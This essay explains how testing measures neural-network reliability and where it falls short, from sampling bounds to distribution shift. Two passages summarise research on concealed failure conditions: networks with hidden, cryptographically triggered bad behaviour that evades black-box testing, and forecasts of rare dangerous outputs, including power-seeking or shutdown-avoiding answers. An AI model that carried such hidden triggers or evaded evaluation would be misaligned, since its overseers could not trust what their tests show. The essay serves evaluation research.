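# The reliability of neural networks: what testing establishes and what it leaves unexplained

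## What a reliability profile is and what would explain it

The reliability of a neural network is the degree to which it consistently does its job correctly under the conditions in which people use it. Neural networks filter email, read X-rays, write software and carry out long tasks on computers, and for most of this work nobody has written down rules for getting from the input to the right output. Engineers therefore learn about reliability mainly by testing. They run a network on many inputs, mark the outputs, and check whether it still succeeds when they change the inputs or the surroundings. These tests yield general statements, such as that accuracy falls on reworded questions. Such a statement can be true, well supported and useful for deciding where to use the network without explaining how the network works or why what it does is right.

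### A function fitted to examples

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that encode the input, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. It multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's results are the output. A training algorithm sets the weights. In supervised learning, the simplest case, developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and the algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs mostly match the labels. Large language models are trained in much the same way, but the examples are mostly ordinary text and the answer to match is the next word or piece of a word.

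Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe this as picking one function f from a large family of candidates. The function labels every possible input, including emails nobody has written yet, and fitting the examples well does not guarantee good labels for the rest. A rich enough family contains a function that fits any set of examples. Developers can train a deep network on pure noise, and it will match its training examples closely but fail on new ones. Developers therefore estimate accuracy on a separate test set, which they never use to pick the function.

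Grote and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a network gives the right label to an example drawn at random from some distribution. Accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the mix of inputs, and the same network can have a different accuracy on each mix.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *test record* contains the inputs that testers tried, the outputs that came back and the marks they gave. Testers use it to try to build a *reliability profile*, a description of how often, where and under what conditions the system succeeds or fails, rather than one average score. An *empirical generalisation* is a general statement about success and failure based on test records, not on the network's internal workings. The remark about reworded questions is an example.

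Every reliability claim concerns some set of inputs, called its *input domain*. For a spam filter, that might be all the English-language messages that reach one company's mail server, so the claim wouldn't cover messages in other languages. The *usage distribution*, which engineers call the operational profile, is how often each kind of input occurs in use. The filter might receive nine internal messages for every external one.

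A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of inputs in training or testing and the mix that the system receives later. Grote and colleagues mention the example of COVID-19, where the virus mutated and many early symptoms lost their predictive value. A network fitted in 2020 might have diagnosed the disease from symptoms such as loss of smell. Two years later, fewer infected patients would have had that symptom, and it would have been weaker evidence of infection.

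A *perturbation* is a change that testers make to an input or to the system's surroundings to see whether the system still succeeds. For example, they might take an email that the filter labelled correctly, change "prize" to "pr1ze" and run the filter on it again.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, some medical images have annotations in the margins, and a network can learn to classify the disease from them. It would then score well on test images from the same collection but badly on images from a clinic that doesn't annotate its images.

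*Robustness* needs more care, because people use the word for so many things. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), whose account Grote and colleagues summarise, treat it as a relation with several blanks to fill in. Someone has to name a target, which is the thing that should stay stable; a modifier, which is the thing that changes; the range over which it may change; and how large a loss is tolerable. For a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the target could be its accuracy, the modifier the make of X-ray machine, the range the five makes that a hospital owns, and the tolerable loss two percentage points. In symbols, with T for the target as it stands, Tₘ for the target after someone has set the modifier to m, and α for the tolerance, the network is robust if

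distance(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in the range.

The cost of errors in the field sets α, so a hospital will want a smaller one than the owner of a junk-mail filter.

Under this definition, a network is not robust if its accuracy drops on just one of the five machines, even if the hospital uses that machine only twice a year and the drop barely changes the average over all patients. A robust network can also be inaccurate. One that guesses at random has the same poor accuracy however the X-rays are changed, so it is robust to nearly everything. The claim that a network is robust is therefore incomplete until the blanks in the definition are filled in.

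### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a classifier mislabels 0.1% of common inputs and 20% of rare ones. Its overall error rate depends on what share of its inputs are rare.

| Common to rare inputs | Error from common inputs | Error from rare inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 : 1 | 0.099% | 0.2% | about 0.3% |
| 80 : 20 | 0.08% | 4% | about 4.1% |

In a million inputs, the network makes about 3,000 mistakes on the 99:1 mix and 41,000 on the 80:20 mix, with the same weights in both cases. Suppose a rival classifier errs on 0.3% of inputs of either kind. On the 99:1 mix, the two have nearly the same error rate, so a ranking by average score would treat them as interchangeable. On the 80:20 mix, the rival still errs on 0.3% of inputs, while the first network errs on about 4.1%.

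The general form of this arithmetic comes from software engineering. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a classifier's probability of misclassification per input by going through the whole input domain, counting 1 for every input that the classifier gets wrong and 0 for every other, and weighting each by the probability that it is the next input to arrive. The result is the share of failures in an endless series of independently drawn inputs. Nobody can go through every possible image one by one, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, cut the input space into small cells. They estimate how often the classifier errs within each cell and how often use will land there, and then combine the two:

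λ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Here p is the share of use that falls in a cell, and e is the error rate inside it. The table above shows this sum for two cells. Each p and e is estimated from a sample and has its own confidence bounds.

λ alone is not enough to recover the terms that went into it, but someone who has those terms can calculate λ for a new mix without new tests, as long as the error rate in each cell has not changed. In the COVID-19 case the error rates did change because the symptoms became less informative, so applying new weights to the old rates would give the wrong answer.

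Users also need to know beforehand which cell they are in. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) studies agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions and using other software. It argues that a good average is of limited value to people who cannot anticipate when an agent will succeed or fail. One of the paper's measures pairs every task the agent completed with every task it failed, and counts the share of pairs in which the agent reported more confidence on the completed one. A score of 1 means that confidence separates success from failure perfectly, and a score of about 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. An agent with 95% average success could have either score.

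Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go further and call mean task success the least informative way to record reliability, because it hides how severe the failures were, whether they came in clusters, and how much the system had been used when they occurred. On their view, a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence, which no longer holds once the conditions or the system change materially. They count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure, and they count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. Another team could classify the same outputs differently and get a different profile.

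### Three questions about a calculator

When people ask whether they understand a neural network, they often treat several questions as one. Considering a calculator helps to separate them, because people know the answers for a calculator.

A reliability profile describes where and how often a system fails. For a working pocket calculator, the profile is short. The calculator adds correctly as long as the numbers fit on the display, and past that point it rounds or shows an error.

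A *mechanistic account* explains a system's success by naming the internal parts and operations that produce it. The vision scientist David Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register in his book *Vision* (1982). The register typically represents numbers as strings of decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. Its wires and transistors perform this procedure, but a child with a pencil could follow the same one. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that a list of the parts would not be enough, since the same parts arranged differently would do something else.

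A *normative account* states what the system ought to compute and why what it does meets that standard. Marr explains why a cash register should add prices rather than multiply them by appealing to what shoppers and shops expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately should change the total. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition. This is slightly too strong, because a register that cubed each price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would also satisfy all of them, yet it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. The conditions do define addition if we also require that an extra one-cent item raise the bill by one cent.

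Marr's argument still holds with the added condition, because all the conditions are about shopping, and nobody would find any of them by inspecting the wiring. Bechtel and Shagrir make the same observation about a nervous system. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, a network of cells in the brainstem converts signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position by mathematical integration. Integration is the right operation because the distance an eye moves is the integral of its velocity. A researcher who traced every connection between those cells would still have to look at the eyes to learn why.

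A complete account of how a machine works does not show that its results are correct. A cash register that always multiplied prices instead of adding them would have as complete a mechanistic account as any other register, but it would charge $25 for two five-dollar items.

The thesis to examine is that testing can establish where and how often a network fails, but not, by itself, what inside the network produces its successes or by what standard its outputs are right.

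The words "by itself" matter, as a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor shows. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, was computing reciprocals of twin primes when he noticed that his computer's Pentium sometimes divided wrongly. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, where the true quotient is about 1.33382. Arithmetic settles the correct quotient, so only the failure rate was in dispute. *Byte* magazine put it at one in nine billion for random operands, but for small whole numbers reduced by one millionth, about one division in 400 is off by at least one part in a million. Ken Shirriff recounts that Intel said the error would occur once in 27,000 years and IBM said every 24 days, estimates that differ by a factor of about 400,000. Intel eventually replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million.

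Shirriff located the Pentium's division fault on the chip itself in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). The Pentium produced a quotient digit by digit, taking each digit from a lookup table, and five entries in the table were wrong. According to *Ken Shirriff Tracks Down Intel's Infamous Pentium FDIV Bug*, mathematicians had already worked out the division algorithm and the five entries in 1995 from the pattern of errors. So a record of failures can sometimes lead people to the mechanism. Marr wrote that different algorithms fail in radically different ways near their limits, and experiments on human perception persuaded him that his own first algorithm for combining the images from the two eyes was not the one the brain uses.

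The mathematicians of 1995 had advantages that a tester of neural networks usually lacks. They knew the exact answer to every division, and engineers had already described methods by which a chip might divide. Even so, they reconstructed only the part of the fault that caused errors. Shirriff examined the silicon and found sixteen entries missing from the division table. Eleven of them never cause a wrong result, so testing the chip's answers could not have exposed them. They still matter to the explanation, because Intel had blamed a faulty script for the other five, while Shirriff takes all sixteen as a sign that its engineers got the mathematics of the table wrong.

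## What counting failures on sampled inputs can establish

Most testers of neural networks lack the advantages that the Pentium's mathematicians had, so they begin by counting failures. They draw a sample of inputs, check the outputs, and use the share of failures to estimate how often the network will fail on untested inputs. They can also use probability theory to work out how far off the estimate is likely to be. The method works well for failure rates of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, but very badly for one in a billion.

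### The size of the sample

Suppose a spam filter labels a fraction p of a company's emails correctly. Nobody knows p. A tester draws n emails independently from the mix that the company receives, and the filter gets a fraction p̂ of them right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts a ceiling on the chance that the sample is off by more than some margin t:

P(|p̂ − p| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

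To have 95% confidence of landing within one percentage point, the tester sets t to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. Then 2nt² must equal ln 40, which is about 3.69, so

n = 3.69 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

Because t is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of emails needed. A margin of half a percentage point takes about 74,000 emails, and a tenth of a point takes 1.84 million. The number needed does not depend on how many emails the company receives or how many weights the network has.

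Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever p is, which makes it conservative. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 9,600 samples for a filter that is right half the time, the case that needs the most samples, and about 1,800 for one that is right 95% of the time. To use the smaller number, though, the tester must already know roughly how accurate the filter is.

Grote and colleagues point out that guarantees of this kind hold only before anyone draws the sample. Up to one sample in twenty will give an estimate that is off by more than the margin, and a tester who has drawn such a sample may have no way to tell.

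### A record without failures

Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests than necessary when failures are rare. Using it to measure an email filter's accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point takes 1.84 million tests. If the tester sees no failures, far fewer tests are enough to show that the filter fails on fewer than 0.1% of emails.

If a network fails on a fraction q of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This probability falls to 5% when nq equals ln 20, or about 3, so a network with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. Therefore, n tests without a failure bound the failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is under 0.1%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box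 Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 2,996 tests for this bound at 95% confidence and 4,606 at 99%.

A single failure weakens the claim quite a bit. The bound becomes about 4.74/n, so 3,000 tests with one failure support only "under 0.16%".

The 95% means that if testers applied the rule to many filters that all failed on at least 0.1% of emails, they would wrongly pass no more than one in twenty. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular filter fails on fewer than 0.1% of emails. To calculate that chance, testers would also need to know how common good and bad filters are.

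### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be much more reliable than that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil airliners. They note that even a system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The requirement as they quote it excludes software faults, which they consider unreasonable where engineers quantify every other risk.

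The rule of three applies to hours as well as inputs, as long as failures occur at a constant average rate. Supporting a claim of at most one failure per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start from a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. They calculate that testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran ten thousand. Testing budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

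Developers repair programs as they go, so they can try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure probabilities and extended it. The line reaches the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find frequent causes of failure first, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

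Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain part of this by the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone. For very reliable systems, testing can't show whether the versions fail independently. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a team could run the versions for a century and most likely never see one.

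These results depend on how fast inputs arrive. A flight controller handles ten or more a second, so its testers must run an enormous number of them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take only 1.3 years. Many neural networks are closer to this case, because a computer can run an image classifier on years' worth of scans in a short time. The main limit is then how fast testers can check the answers. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and a hospital would need a trusted diagnosis for every scan.

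Testing can support more modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the pessimism about airliners, which concerns targets several orders of magnitude stricter.

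### What the numbers take for granted

These calculations all assume that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 emails by rewording 300 originals ten times each. If the filter treats all ten versions of an email alike, the tester has only 300 separate results, and finding no failures supports a failure rate under 1% rather than under 0.1%.

The sample also has to follow the usage distribution. The earlier classifier's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.1% when rare inputs became common. Littlewood and Strigini report that test-based predictions have been accurate in industrial use when the test cases were statistically representative. They add that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

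The system must also stay the same. Repairing a program after a failure may introduce a new fault of any severity, so Littlewood and Strigini would regain confidence only after the repaired program had run for a long time without trouble. Pan and colleagues similarly say that developers of AI systems should document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. A developer who rewrites a language model's instructions every week can rely on at most a week of tests for each version, unless there is some reason to think the older results still apply.

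Finally, nobody may use the test set to choose the network. Suppose 100 networks are all exactly 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated. If they are tested on the same 1,000 emails, the luckiest will typically score about 92.4%, and a developer who reports that score will overstate the network's accuracy by more than two points. A larger sample can fix this if the developer settles on the 100 candidates beforehand. By Hoeffding's inequality, a one-point margin that holds for all 100 at once takes about 41,500 emails, instead of 18,400 for a single network.

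Developers usually look at the scores, adjust the network and try again, which makes it hard to say how many candidates they have searched. Grote and colleagues conclude that a test set is good for only one use.

### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know who built it, by what methods, and how its predecessors performed. In Bayesian reliability assessment, they express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then use Bayes' theorem to update it with the test results. This gives them a probability that the system will survive some further period, which people wrongly think a 95% confidence bound provides.

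Littlewood and Strigini use a prior from the gamma family, with two adjustable numbers a and b. The expected failure rate is a/b before testing. After x failures in t₀ hours it is

(a + x) / (b + t₀).

The prior therefore works much like an earlier test in which the system ran for *b* hours and failed *a* times. It can substitute for testing only to the extent that the beliefs behind it are sound.

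A flat prior, which favours no failure rate over any other, can represent the view of someone with no relevant knowledge. Under this prior, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand, and about a 0.1% chance of another million.

A short test can support a strong reliability claim if the prior is already strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, testers have seen a thousand hours without failure and want to claim an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. Under one prior that supports this claim, the chance of surviving the million hours was already 45.8% before the test. The test added only about four percentage points, so nearly all of the confidence came from the prior.

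A development method's good track record gives only limited assurance about the next system. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, and engineers knew nothing about the method beforehand, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will succeed. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure even if the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A strong prior is even harder to justify for neural networks because, as Grote and colleagues note, there is no widely accepted theory of why deep networks generalise as well as they do.

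Doubts about the prior also limit how low a failure probability one can claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, observe that people can rarely be certain of a reliability claim, so expert judgement seems bound to remain important. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, the system might fail every time, so the worst-case chance of failure on the next use is about 1%, almost all of which comes from the expert's doubt.

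### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail mark doesn't record how likely a query is to fail. When a language model produces its answers partly at random, the same query can get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the thousandth time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. The software engineers of 1993 also wanted to predict failures too rare to appear in tests, but they didn't have this extra evidence. A query with a chance of one in 10,000 and a query with a chance of one in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single test, though the first is 100,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour.

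They then ask how high the riskiest query's probability will be as the number of queries grows. Write Q(n) for the level that only one query in n reaches. The method converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In terms of Q, the line means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

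Here is an invented case in which the factor is one half:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who stopped at 1,000 queries would probably have seen no bad output, but the trend points to trouble at 100,000.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which they could calculate without sampling many answers. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or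 a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled 100 or more answers per query and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed one half. They also varied the instructions given to a model that answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In that test, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

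The method extracts more information from a small test than the rule of three, but it needs an assumption that the rule of three doesn't need. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, allows three shapes for the far end of a distribution under fairly general conditions, and the straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using ten points makes the fit sensitive to chance and that a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. Their test queries and later queries also came from the same source, whereas a real attacker would adapt.

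They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but the experiments cover increases of at most three orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli had pointed out that experiments on moderately reliable systems can show that a model of software failure is wrong, but can't show that it is right for extremely reliable systems. The forecasts' success so far is good evidence about the next factor of ten or a hundred, and weaker evidence about a factor of a million.

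Extrapolating along a straight line also assumes that the worst inputs differ from ordinary ones only in degree. If a network responds quite differently to a few inputs, the ten highest scores among the ordinary inputs may not reveal this.

### When failure depends on a hidden condition

Suppose a network fails only under a condition that holds for one test input in 10,000. If a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random, the chance that none meets the condition is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. With 10,000 inputs the chance is still 37%, and it takes about 30,000 to reduce the chance to 5%, as the rule of three implies.

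Srivastava builds on this intuition to derive limits on black-box evaluation, in which testers see a network's outputs but not its weights. The paper is a single-author preprint dated 20 February 2026. Its main result compares a safe network with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs unless a hidden condition holds. Let ε be the share of test inputs that meet the condition, δ the share in actual use, and L the extra loss when it holds. However cleverly testers analyse m random tests, their estimate of the risk in use will have an expected error, for at least one of the two networks, of at least

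(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the condition that holds for one test input in 10,000 holds for half of all inputs in use and always causes a failure, then δ is 0.5, L is 1, and 1,000 tests leave an expected error of at least 11 percentage points. This formula understates the difficulty. About 90% of the time, both networks show no failures in the 1,000 tests, although one never fails in use and the other fails half the time. For any estimate between 0% and 50% based on that shared record, the errors for the two networks add up to 50 percentage points.

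The large error arises because the condition is far more common in use than in testing. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. If the condition were as rare in use as in the tests, it would cause failures on only 0.01% of inputs, well below the 0.3% upper bound given by 1,000 tests without a failure. The theorem thus describes precisely what happens when the sample does not follow the usage distribution, and it does not refute the rule of three.

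A tester who thinks of snow can test in snow, so Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input in light of earlier results. In this construction, a scrambling function scatters the bad inputs so evenly that choosing inputs works no better than sampling them at random. But the guaranteed error is then only (εL/4)(1 − mε), which in the same example is about 0.002 percentage points. To produce a large gap between testing and use, Srivastava uses cryptography. The network fails only on inputs that contain the solution to a puzzle, and the people who supply inputs in use have a secret key for solving it. No tester with realistic computing power could find such an input. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it doesn't hold if testers can run the puzzle-making function themselves.

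The main theorem also assumes that the two networks are indistinguishable whenever the condition is absent. Srivastava tries to relax the assumption that their outputs differ completely when the condition is present, but the version for testers who choose their inputs is inconsistent with the original theorem. When the outputs differ completely, its formula gives zero, while the original theorem gives a positive error. This does not affect the bound for random tests. All the bounds concern networks constructed to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained networks contain such hidden conditions.

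## Whether measured reliability carries over to new data and to use

People nearly always use a network on a somewhat different mix of inputs from the one it was tested on. Researchers estimate the resulting loss of accuracy by testing the same networks on two sets of inputs and comparing the results.

### Rebuilt test sets

The mildest comparison of this kind deliberately changes only the individual inputs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for about a decade. They drew the images from the original sources and gave labellers the original instructions, which produced 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran a wide range of classifiers on the old and new sets.

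| Classifier | Test set | Old accuracy | New accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network tested | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% (94.5–96.4) |
| VGG-15 | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 84.9% (83.2–86.4) |
| Random features, an older method | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% (71.1–75.1) |
| Best network tested | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% (71.3–73.1) |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% (66.1–67.9) |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% (43.0–45.0) |

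Every classifier lost accuracy, but the ranking barely changed. A straight line describes the relation well. On CIFAR-10,

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 percentage points,

and on ImageNet the slope is 1.11. Because both slopes are above 1, the classifiers that were better on the old images also lost less on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop = sampling error + overfitting to the old test images + difference between the two distributions.

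Sampling error explains little of the lost accuracy. With 10,000 images, it is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, and the networks lost more than ten. The results also count against overfitting, which people usually suspected because developers had tuned their networks on the same test images for years. The later networks had more opportunity to overfit, yet they lost less accuracy than the early ones. A decade of reuse apparently did less damage than expected under the rule that a test set is good for only one use. The experiment can't rule out overfitting that caused about the same loss in every network, because that would leave both the ranking and the slope unchanged.

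The remaining explanation is the difference between the distributions, and a surprisingly small choice in how images were selected mattered. For ImageNet, online workers picked the candidate photographs that showed a given category, such as a breed of dog. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who picked each image and built three test sets with different shares.

| How the researchers chose images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy |
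|---|---|---|
| To match the old set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but accuracy differs by about 14 points depending on which set is used. That is roughly the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

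The match in the top row was also worse than it looked. Each share came from only about ten workers, so if most candidate photographs are mediocre, many of those that eight out of ten workers picked will be mediocre ones that scored well by chance. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from a test set that was harder than its makers had intended, though it may have been harder only for networks. In a check on CIFAR-10, people's average accuracy hardly differed between the old images and the new images that were hardest for networks.

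A rebuilt test set can show whether a score holds when the measurement is carefully repeated, but not which property of the new images makes them difficult. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet provides stronger evidence about which of two networks is better than about their absolute error rates. Someone could rely on the old scores to choose between the networks in the table, but not to ensure an error rate below 20%, because the best network's error rate was 17.1% on the old images and 27.8% on the new ones.

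### One line through many networks

The same regularity appears under larger changes. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. To keep the points from bunching up near 100%, they stretched both axes with the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

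On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. R² measures how much of the variation the line accounts for, and it equals 1 if every point lies on the line.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | The worst-served region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
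| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, longer training, more examples or different training settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Existing theory bounded the gap between the two accuracies by a measure of how different the two distributions are. The points could scatter anywhere within that bound, so the theory didn't predict such regularity.

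Recht and colleagues had already shown how a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and the network labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy on it is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

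The probit transform inverts Φ, so the transformed accuracy is a linear function of skill. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but its transformed accuracy is linear in the same skill, so the two transformed accuracies are linear in each other.

If every image in a test set has the same difficulty, τ = 0, a network with skill 2 gets 97.7% right and one with skill 1 gets 84.1%. On a second set, where every image has τ = 1, the scores fall to 84.1% and 50%, so the better network loses 14 points and the worse one 34. This would explain why better networks tend to lose less. Recht and colleagues warn against treating the model as the true explanation. It assumes that every network finds the same images hard, so it can't represent networks that are good at different kinds of images.

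Miller and colleagues tried a different model, in which the examples of each class form a cloud of points and the shift moves or stretches the clouds in ways unrelated to the networks being tested. This model also produces a line. Under it, the line should break down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, and they checked this on CIFAR-10 with an experiment that the pattern of scores alone would not have suggested. R² was only 0.44 when they added noise that was equally strong in all directions, but 0.93 when the noise was shaped like the variation in the images.

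Finding the line ordinarily takes labelled data from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to avoid some of this labelling by measuring how often two networks give the same output, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. This rate of agreement often follows a line like the one for accuracy. But two networks can also agree on a wrong answer, so the method depends on the pattern continuing to hold in the new setting.

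### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue used to test whether networks can detect breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove this variation.

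On some datasets, networks that score higher on data like their training data score lower on data that differs from it. For example, a network might learn to associate cows with grass. The more it relies on the grass, the higher it scores on ordinary farm photographs and the lower it scores on photographs of cows on a beach. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such trade-offs on Camelyon17 and on four of five further datasets.

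The researchers also explain why earlier studies had missed these trade-offs. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten random starting points for each length. In most of the ten groups of models, one for each pretrained network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. When the researchers plotted all ten groups together but included only the models trained for ten passes, the trade-off disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Many studies select networks by their accuracy on familiar data, which discards the ones that would have revealed the trade-off.

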